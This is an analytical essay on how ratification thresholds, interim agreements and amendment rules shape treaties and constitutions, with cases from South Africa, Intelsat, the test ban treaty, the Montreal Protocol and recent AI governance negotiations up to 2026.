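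Supporters of referendums argue that a public vote makes a constitution more legitimate, so that people defend it and it lasts. *The Citizen as Founder*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, reports "some limited support" for effects of ratification on legitimacy, conflict and endurance. That support is very limited, because the article tests only what the constitutions contain. In a sample of 413 constitutions, those put to a referendum provided for elections to an average of 2.26 out of six kinds of public office, compared with 1.8 for the others. Of those put to a referendum, 87 per cent also provided for future referendums, compared with 45 per cent of the whole sample.

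Those results suggest that drafters who expect a public vote offer the public more, though Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could explain them. The 2007 estimates of constitutional lifespans are more useful on endurance. They linked public ratification to a longer life only in democracies, so a referendum may help a constitution last where voters are free to reject it, which is also where the referendum is most likely to fail.

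### When a treaty starts to bind

A treaty's drafters can choose how many states must ratify it before it enters into force, and whether particular states must be among them. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court required ratification by any 60 states. States adopted it in July 1998, the total passed 60 in April 2002, when ten states ratified on the same day, and the statute entered into force that July. No single state was essential, so none could demand concessions in return for ratifying, and the rule gave the court's supporters no reason to wait for the United States, China, Russia or India.

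To enter into force, the Paris Agreement on climate change needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. On the figures the negotiators used, China accounted for about 20 per cent, the United States for 18 and Russia for 7.5. No one country could block the agreement by staying out, but those three together could have, because all the others produced only 54.5 per cent. China and the United States joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

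The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows how a size condition can go wrong. To enter into force, it needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States, with 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001, the threshold could not be met without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, some months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the WTO. Drafters who set a threshold therefore need to consider which members' ratification would become essential if the largest member left.

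Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's named-state condition, all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, describes these states as the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. Even if each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 per cent.

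Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty is still not in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026. According to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*, the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states it requires: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Under the Rome Statute's rule, the ban would have taken effect long ago, but without most of the countries that might want to test nuclear weapons.

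The condition makes sense because a nuclear power gives up more by renouncing tests if a rival can still test. But it gives Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, the same power to block the treaty as the United States. It also prevented consensus on the treaty. India objected that the clause was unprecedented and contrary to customary law, and complained that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a fixed date. It then blocked the draft in the Conference on Disarmament, so the text went to the General Assembly instead.

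A long list of required ratifiers also lets each holdout wait for the others. In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 67 votes in favor. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. If that was Russia's real reason, American ratification might lead Russia to ratify again, and perhaps China to follow. But a senator who doubts that India, Pakistan and North Korea will ever ratify has little reason to support going first.

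The test ban has had some effect anyway. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide system for detecting explosions, and only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017. It is uncertain how much the treaty contributed to this restraint, because the main nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1996 for their own reasons. The restraint is also fragile, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

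Shorter lists of required ratifiers have worked much better. To enter into force, the UN Charter needed ratification by the five permanent Security Council members and a majority of the other signatories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 others. It did not require ratification by China or France, which joined only in 1992.

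| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | five named states and a majority of the other signatories | four months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | three named states and any 40 others | under two years |
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions | seven years |
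| Rome Statute, 1998 | any 60 states | four years |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | eleven months |

These treaties also differ in ways other than their entry-into-force rules. The states named in the 1945 and 1968 treaties had led the drafting and wanted the treaties, but the test ban's list included some governments that had opposed the text from the start. The Paris Agreement also placed lighter obligations on its parties, since each country sets its own target.

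The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs only five ratifications to enter into force, which makes it easy to start but gives no assurance about which countries will join. A rule requiring ratification by both the United States and China would assure each that it would not be bound without the other, but it would also let either one keep the treaty from entering into force. A condition based on each country's share of the world's AI computing power would probably have the same effect without naming any country, because those two hold so much of it.

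## Interim agreements, deadlock rules and scheduled revision

Drafters can make a text easier to ratify by making some of it temporary. An interim agreement sets terms for a limited period and commits the parties to negotiate permanent ones later. Drafters can also postpone a disputed question, or include a procedure for updating the text without a new treaty.

Temporary terms help most when the parties disagree about who will be stronger later. Suppose A and B could jointly run a project worth 100 a year for 15 years. For the first five years A could earn 60 a year alone and B nothing, so they would split the project 80 to 20. B expects to catch up by year six and then get half, while A expects to stay ahead and keep getting 80.

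If they work separately for five years before making a deal, A expects 5 × 60 + 10 × 80 = 1,100 in total and B expects 10 × 50 = 500. Neither will accept less than that from a permanent deal today. But the project is worth only 1,500, which is less than the 1,600 they expect between them, so no permanent split can satisfy both. If they agree to split it 80 to 20 for five years and then renegotiate, A expects 5 × 80 + 10 × 80 = 1,200 and B expects 5 × 20 + 10 × 50 = 600. Both are better off, without having to settle their disagreement about the future.

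### South Africa's interim constitution

By the early 1990s South Africa's National Party government and the African National Congress (ANC) both accepted that white minority rule would end, but they disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The ANC expected to win an election and wanted an elected assembly to write it. The National Party expected to lose and wanted guarantees before anyone voted. In March 1992 the ANC proposed giving an elected body four months to write the constitution, then dissolving it and holding new elections if it failed, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform*. The talks broke down that May, partly over the size of the majority the elected body would need.

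South Africa's negotiators solved the problem by planning two constitutions. They agreed on an interim one in November 1993, and it took effect with the first election open to all races, in April 1994. For five years it guaranteed cabinet seats to every party with at least 5 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly. It also required the two houses of the new Parliament to sit together as a Constitutional Assembly and write the final text. That text had to comply with 34 principles the negotiators had already settled, on matters such as basic rights, the separation of powers and the powers of the provinces, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it did.

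The National Party could accept an elected assembly because the assembly could not remove the main guarantees. The ANC could accept those guarantees because elected members would write the constitution and compulsory power-sharing would end in 1999.

The interim constitution also specified what would happen if the Assembly failed to agree. The Constitutional Assembly's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* (1996) contains the final version of these deadlock rules:

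1. The Assembly had two years from the National Assembly's first sitting, until 8 May 1996, to pass a text with the votes of two-thirds of all its members.
2. If a draft had a majority but not two-thirds, a panel of constitutional experts had 30 days to propose amendments, on which the panel had to be unanimous. The Assembly then had 14 days to vote again, with the same threshold.
3. If that failed, a simple majority of the Assembly could approve a text, which went to the Constitutional Court and then to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent of the votes.
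4. If voters rejected the text, or if none had majority support, the President had to dissolve Parliament and call an election. The new assembly would have one year, and it would need only 60 per cent of its members.

South African History Online gives the ANC 312 of the 490 seats, the National Party 99, the Inkatha Freedom Party 48 and four smaller parties 31 between them. Two-thirds was 327 votes, so the ANC was 15 short. Blocking a text took 164 votes, so no other party had a veto alone, though together they had 178. In principle the ANC could have reached 327 with only the liberal Democratic Party and the radical Pan Africanist Congress, which had 15 seats between them, but it would have been hard to please both.

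Each step of the deadlock procedure favoured the ANC more than the last. Under a 60 per cent rule, a new assembly of the same size would need 294 votes, fewer than the ANC already had. The ANC had won almost 63 per cent of the vote in 1994, so it could hope to win a referendum alone. The smaller parties therefore had good reason to settle while the threshold was still two-thirds. The ANC had reasons to settle too, since its 1994 vote share would have given it a margin of less than three points in a referendum, and a new election would have prolonged uncertainty about the country's future. According to South African History Online, the ANC's strength weighed heavily on the other parties, but reaching consensus mattered more in the end.

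South Africa's Constitutional Assembly revised the deadlock rules on 29 March 1996, less than six weeks before the deadline. According to an Assembly paper, members wanted to ensure that a draft could still go to the experts if it missed two-thirds on 8 May. This was close to an extension, but the ANC could not grant it alone because changing the rules also took two-thirds. In Iraq in 2005, the majority parties could vote themselves more time without anyone else's agreement.

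The parties never had to use the procedure. In the final days, the ANC and the National Party settled their last disputes, which were over property, language in schools and employers' right to lock out strikers. Both voted for the text on 8 May. The Freedom Front, an Afrikaner nationalist party, abstained, and Inkatha, which had boycotted the Assembly, stayed away, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *South Africa Adopts New Constitution*. Inkatha's main demand was for stronger provinces, but the other parties could reach two-thirds without Inkatha's votes, so the deadlock rules put no pressure on them to meet that demand.

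### The Court sends the text back

The Constitutional Court heard nine days of argument in July 1996 from the Assembly, five political parties and members of the public. It refused to certify the text on 6 September, in *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*. The judges found, among other faults, that the text gave the provinces substantially weaker powers than the interim constitution had, made the bill of rights too easy to amend, and did not protect independent watchdogs such as the Auditor-General well enough. They said the Assembly should have little trouble correcting them.

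The Assembly had three months to respond but passed an amended text in five weeks, on 11 October. The Court certified it on 4 December, and the constitution came into force in February 1997. Because of a principle agreed in 1993, the changes strengthened the provinces somewhat, and Inkatha got part of what it had given up by staying away.

Elster's three assemblies set aside the limits that others had placed on them. South Africa's Assembly kept to its limits, probably because a court could reject its text and it had no legal way to adopt a constitution without the court's approval. The Heritage Portal raises the objection that unelected judges tested an elected assembly's work against principles written by unelected negotiators. That is true, but without those principles the National Party would probably not have agreed to an elected assembly in 1993.

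### Intelsat's unequal beginning

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, ran the first global network of communications satellites. When serious talks on it began in 1964, only the United States had launched such satellites. The US government had created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build the network with other countries.

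An American position paper from February 1964, printed in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". European countries would need several years to launch their own communications satellites, and much longer to compete. The paper expected them to demand assurances about the organisation's final structure in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one. Comsat wanted to negotiate with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. In March, the *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that separate talks might not be possible.

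The interim agreements entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day governments signed them, because only two governments had to accept them (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Members of the governing committee had votes in proportion to their share of the costs. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent between them, which would reduce every founder's share by the same proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

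The other members still had some protection. On 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. At the start that meant 73.5 votes, so the United States could block anything but needed partners to pass anything important. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, which was less than the 12.5 needed, so Europe could block a decision if it stayed united. But if the committee could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The United States could then pass the decision with the votes of those three countries and none from Europe.

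European governments accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they could not. By joining they got satellite service, access to the technology, a chance at contracts and a written promise that all members could help determine policy under the permanent agreement. Both sides expected Europe to be stronger by the time of the renegotiation, which the American negotiators wanted to postpone for as long as they could.

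The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The aim was to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement would continue until a permanent one replaced it, so the United States lost nothing by delay.

The conference opened in February 1969 and met again in 1970 and 1971. Delegates based the final text on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The text entered into force on 12 February 1973, three years late, after ratification by two-thirds of the interim members holding at least two-thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half the shares, so it could have kept the interim terms in force by not ratifying.

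| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, in force 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, never below about 50.6% | in line with use of the system, at most 40% |
| Important decisions | the largest member's votes plus 12.5, or plus 8.5 after 60 days on some matters | at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors but three |
| Management | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
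| Assembly of governments | none | one vote per state |

Under the new terms, which the United Nations Treaty Series published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the United States lost its veto. The board had about twenty governors and could overrule the United States if all but three of them agreed, so the United States needed three other governors to block a decision. The handover of management from Comsat also had firmer dates than the original renegotiation. The board had to report on permanent management within four years, the assembly had to decide within five, and Comsat's contract ended after six regardless.

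The United States probably gave up its majority because it wanted other countries' cooperation more than control of the committee. A global network needed ground stations abroad, and a purely American one would have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union. Membership grew from 15 countries to 170, according to Joseph Pelton, a former Intelsat executive, in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025). The annual charge for a voice circuit fell from $64,000 to about $10,000 by the early 1980s.

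Forethought recommends interim agreements for an international project to build advanced AI, partly because they are quick to make. It also notes the main difficulty, that a country that expects its lead to grow has less reason to trade future influence for speed. In 1964 almost everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but nobody can be nearly as confident that the American or Chinese lead in AI will shrink. If the lead grows, the weaker members will get worse terms from renegotiation than they had under the interim agreement.

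### Changing a treaty without a new one

A framework convention sets general aims, regular meetings and a duty to report, and leaves specific obligations to later treaties called protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the convention's adoption, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol required binding cuts. Other frameworks took longer to produce a protocol. The Kyoto Protocol came five years after the 1992 climate convention, and the first protocol to the WHO's 2003 tobacco convention took nine years.

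Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so a state can join the framework and refuse every later protocol. The United States, for example, joined the climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol. Proposals for a framework convention on AI carry the same risk. A framework brings reluctant states into negotiations but does little to change what they are willing to sign.

The Montreal Protocol has separate procedures for two kinds of change. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Changing the size or timing of cuts in a chemical already on the list takes an "adjustment", which binds every party about six months after official notice, without ratification. The parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it, provided that majority includes most of the developing countries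 voting and most of the other countries voting.

Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote on an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. It needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Twenty developed countries, 13 per cent of the total, can therefore block it. With this protection in place, the parties moved quickly. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. A 1990 adjustment required them to stop almost completely by 2000, and a 1992 adjustment moved the deadline to 1996. The parties have made their adjustments by consensus, but objecting states knew they could be outvoted.

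A majority rule would not have produced such fast cuts if industry had not found substitutes. Governments also knew in advance that an adjustment could change only the numbers for chemicals they had already agreed to control. A rule that let two-thirds of the parties create new obligations on any subject would deter many governments from ratifying. Intelsat's members set a similar limit in 1964. Two-thirds of them could amend the agreement on finance and operations for everyone, but they could not impose a new financial obligation on a member without its consent.

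Some treaties go further and count silence as consent. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, and the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never got enough acceptances. Governments mostly had no objection to them but did not complete the paperwork. The 1974 convention therefore reversed the default for technical rules. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Because a state that objects in time is not bound by the change, the rule solves only the problem of governments failing to respond.

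The WHO's International Health Regulations, which cover outbreak reporting, work in much the same way. Amendments adopted in June 2024 took effect in September 2025 for all members except those that had rejected them, such as the United States. The Pandemic Agreement, whose annex was postponed, does not yet bind any country.

A treaty with an expiry date ends unless the parties act, which strengthens whoever is less satisfied with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required the other members to do without. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. At the 1995 conference, the countries without nuclear weapons obtained several pledges, including one to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and the parties then made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The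 countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire, and the test ban treaty is still not in force.

A treaty can also expire when both sides would have been better off keeping it. New START, the arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026 with no successor ready, leaving no binding limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

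### What can go wrong

Interim terms can become permanent by default. Suppose the 80 to 20 split between A and B continues until both agree to change it. In year six, A has no reason to agree. If B cannot leave, it gets 20 a year for 15 years, a total of 300, when it could have had 500 by waiting. Weaker parties should therefore insist on an expiry date or a right to leave. Intelsat's members could withdraw on three months' notice, which probably made the American promise more believable.

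The Oslo agreements between Israel and the Palestinians created an interim arrangement for the West Bank and Gaza that was supposed to give way to a permanent settlement by May 1999. The two sides never reached one, and the interim division of the West Bank into three zones is still in place. The Oslo negotiators had specified no consequence for failing to agree, whereas South Africa's had specified one for every failure, ending in a new election. Israel, which controlled most of the territory, could also tolerate the interim terms more easily than the Palestinians could.

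Provisional terms that last are sometimes good ones. West Germany's drafters intended the 1949 constitution to serve only until the country reunited, but the Germans kept it in 1990 because it had worked.

Postponed questions can also come back at a worse time. Constitution drafters postpone questions mainly by using vague wording or by leaving them for a future legislature to settle "by law" (Ginsburg and Dixon, *Deciding not to decide*). Iraq's 2005 constitution postponed the status of Kirkuk, an oil-rich area that both the Kurds and the central government claimed, and promised a referendum there by the end of 2007, which never took place. In 2017, after the Kurds included Kirkuk in a referendum on independence, Iraqi troops took it by force.

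India's constitution gave Hindi 15 years to replace English as the language of central government. As the date approached in January 1965, protests broke out in the Tamil-speaking south and dozens of people died. Parliament then let English continue indefinitely. The delay caused a crisis, but trying to impose Hindi in 1950, when the state was much weaker, might have caused a worse one. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff, 2016) describes how judges in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia have strengthened their position by putting off confrontations, though delay sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict.

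Whether it is wise to postpone a decision depends mostly on what will change in the meantime. South Africa's parties contested an election and governed together between agreeing on the interim constitution and adopting the final one. The election showed how much support each party had. In Iraq, nothing that happened after 2005 was likely to make the dispute over Kirkuk easier to settle.

Revision can also undo protections. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that are easier to amend last longer, but a majority that can easily update a text can also remove the clauses that persuaded others to accept it. Intelsat had a duty to serve every country on equal terms. From 1984 the United States encouraged private competitors, and Intelsat's managers came to think that governments made business decisions too slowly (Hecker 2005, *Telecommunications*, testimony to Congress). In July 2001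 the members transferred its satellites to a private company and left a small intergovernmental body to monitor the remaining public duties. Poor countries kept some protection but lost their vote on how the satellites were run. By then fibre-optic cables had taken much of Intelsat's business, so keeping the old structure might not have preserved the service.

South Africa's 34 principles protected minorities only while the final text was being written. Once the Court certified the constitution, the principles lapsed, and Parliament could amend the text under the constitution's own amendment rules. Most changes need the votes of two-thirds of the National Assembly, and changes to the founding values, such as equality and the rule of law, need three-quarters. The ANC won more than two-thirds of the seats in 2004 but never reached three-quarters, so it could have changed most of the bargain,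 though not the founding values, without the opposition.

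## How AI agreements have been negotiated so far

Governments have used four main processes to negotiate agreements about AI. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024. The United Nations created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion in 2025. In 2026, China and several dozen other countries agreed to found a new organisation in Shanghai.

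### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms, have discussed such weapons since 2014. The CCW has 128 parties, and they make decisions by consensus.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts could therefore draft clauses as long as they did not say whether the clauses would bind anyone. The group met for three years under a Dutch chair and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons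 talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure of getting any agreement.

The experts reached agreement by weakening the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the September report heavily watered-down. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the verdict is partisan. The text was still not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

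Most active participants wanted to go further. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the November review conference launch negotiations. The proposal before the conference was for a legally binding protocol to the CCW by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

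The supporters might not have won even under a two-thirds rule. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready were just over half of the 128. If only those 66 had voted yes, a two-thirds majority would have required at least 29 of the other 62 to abstain or stay away, leaving no more than 33 votes against. Support was probably higher by November, but the supporters would still have needed to persuade many undecided governments.

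Russia and the United States opposed binding rules before the conference opened, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. Both have argued for years that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. The United States adds that more precise weapons could spare civilians, and Russia adds that states have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

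Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war depend on a person who weighs the harm to civilians before an attack and can be held responsible for it afterwards. Without new rules, they say, nobody knows how much human control the law requires. Campaigners also think the two governments mainly want to develop the weapons without restrictions. This is plausible, since both are investing heavily in them, but a government could have that motive and still be right that existing law applies.

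### Five days in Geneva

The conference lost its first day when Russia blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the blockage to a dispute over observers' rights. The main drafting then took place behind closed doors, with the text on a screen. Løvold's account gives the sequence of drafts.

| When | What the parties would commit to |
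|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | the same, but with brackets around "negotiate" (or "consider and formulate") and "protocol" (or "instrument or instruments") |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
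| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The supporters accepted "instrument" in place of "protocol", so the result could be a political declaration. They also gave up the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, so the instrument need not forbid anything. Finally, they accepted "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", a word governments associate with treaties. "Elaborate" commits governments to little more than drafting a text.

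Nearly all of these concessions came from the side that wanted a treaty, as usually happens on the last night of talks that require consensus. Russia's position was also strong because its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected that Russia was playing Putnam's two-level game by exaggerating its domestic constraints. The other delegations could not check the claim, and whether or not it was true, only they were able to make concessions.

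The United States got much the same result without objecting as visibly at the end. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the shortfall to opposition from both countries. When decisions require consensus, governments that agree with a determined objector can let it take the blame.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement". That is partly justified, because the new mandate covers an instrument, with 2028 as the date, and not only elements of one, as before. But nothing happens if the parties miss 2028, and the objectors preferred having no rules anyway. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations,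 and it passed without consequences.

Even if the parties write a protocol by 2028, they will have to adopt it by consensus, and it would then need 20 ratifications to enter into force.

A vote in another forum would be easy to win but would settle less. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against it. The United States voted for it, then voted against a similar one in late 2025. As with landmines in 1996, such a majority overstates how many governments would sign a treaty, because the resolution did not commit them to anything.

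### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all the EU's members, Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. Its Committee of Ministers set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and in 2022 told a successor committee to write one. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations from documents and interviews with participants.

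All 46 members of the Council of Europe, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft the organization's AI treaty, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Only the members could vote. The Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty with two-thirds of the votes cast, but the negotiators sought consensus throughout.

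The drafting committee first met in April 2022, after nearly three years of studies and consultation. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, deliberately slowed the talks because the EU was still writing its own AI law, the AI Act, and because the Commission had no mandate from the member governments until November 2022. Serious negotiation began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024. The ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

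The drafting group admitted only states, and its documents were classified. Governments said this would let them work faster and speak more candidly, since positions had been leaking. Civil-society organisations saw drafts at some stages but had little time to comment, and classification kept them from consulting their members. They often repeated their written comments aloud in the full meetings to make sure someone had noticed them. Hoxtell credits them with some gains, including a requirement to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights. They did not win on either of the two most disputed questions, private companies and national security.

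Companies could attend on similar terms, but they had less to complain about. Far fewer of their representatives attended after July 2023, when the committee released a consolidated draft. By then they could see that the treaty would set general principles for governments to apply and would put few new obligations on companies, so their absence suggests that they expected to lose little.

### Companies and national security

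The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. The Biden administration could regulate federal agencies by executive order, but Congress had passed no general AI law, so American negotiators said they could sign only with an opt-in. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them, and the American approach prevailed.

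The United States won this argument although it had no vote. The members could have adopted a stricter text without the agreement of Canada, Japan and the United States, but the three might then not have signed, and many EU governments had decided that wide membership mattered more than a demanding text. The EU also gave up little, because its companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

The final clause is a little stronger than a pure opt-in. Under Article 3 of the treaty, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies and publicly declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the first declarations. Norway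 will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

The two sides reversed roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join while exempting its security services. The EU's member governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually accepted that the Europeans could not change their position. The treaty does not require parties to apply it to AI that protects their national security, although under its terms they are expected to respect international law in that area. It excludes national defence entirely and most research on systems not yet in use.

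The Commission and the Russian delegation in Geneva both benefited from lacking the authority to agree. The Commission's limit was easier to verify because EU governments had argued about it openly for months.

The Council of Europe's treaty forbids reservations, apart from one for federal states, but these exemptions already cover most of what a reluctant government would have wanted to reserve. Each party appoints its own body to oversee compliance and reports to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit how much the treaty achieves, while its general wording may help it keep up with the technology.

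### One ratification out of five

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratifications.

The EU signed as one party on behalf of its 27 countries, so its ratification counts once. It is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it does not count towards the three member states required. Of the other 20 signatories, 15 are member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three of those 15. A three-month waiting period follows, so even if four ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

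Five ratifications is a very low threshold, and Article 3 requires little that these governments would find hard to accept. The delay, now thirty-one months since adoption, is most likely due to slow paperwork and low priority, as with the WTO's amendments. A government that expects no benefit until others join also has little reason to hurry. Whatever the cause, a low threshold does not by itself produce ratifications.

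The treaty's later rules are stricter than its opening ones. An amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it. Once the treaty is in force, a state that did not help write it can join only if every party agrees to invite it, so any one party could keep China out.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

World leaders agreed in September 2024, in a non-binding UN text called the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments. Costa Rica and Spain led the consultations on the details, and companies and civil-society organisations could also give their views. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states can vote, adopted the resulting resolution on 26 August 2025 without holding a vote.

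The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. Under the resolution, they summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year and may not prescribe policy. The resolution also excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets yearly, with its first session set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary, which governments do not have to accept.

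Neither body needed a treaty, so no state had to ratify anything. The resolution took effect when the Assembly adopted it, and the only later step was to appoint the 40 members, whom the Secretary-General had chosen after an open call.

The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the United States objected to the appointments, arguing that the UN should not dictate AI governance. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The American objection would have stopped the panel under the rules of the weapons talks, but it could not do so under the Assembly's rules. The panel includes two Americans despite the objection.

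The Assembly could override the United States because the panel needs little from the US government. Scientists can summarise published research without a government's permission, but they will find it harder to assess the strongest systems because the companies that build them hold much of the evidence. An inspectorate that had to enter American data centres could not begin work without US consent, even with 117 votes in the Assembly.

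### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding treaty there on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

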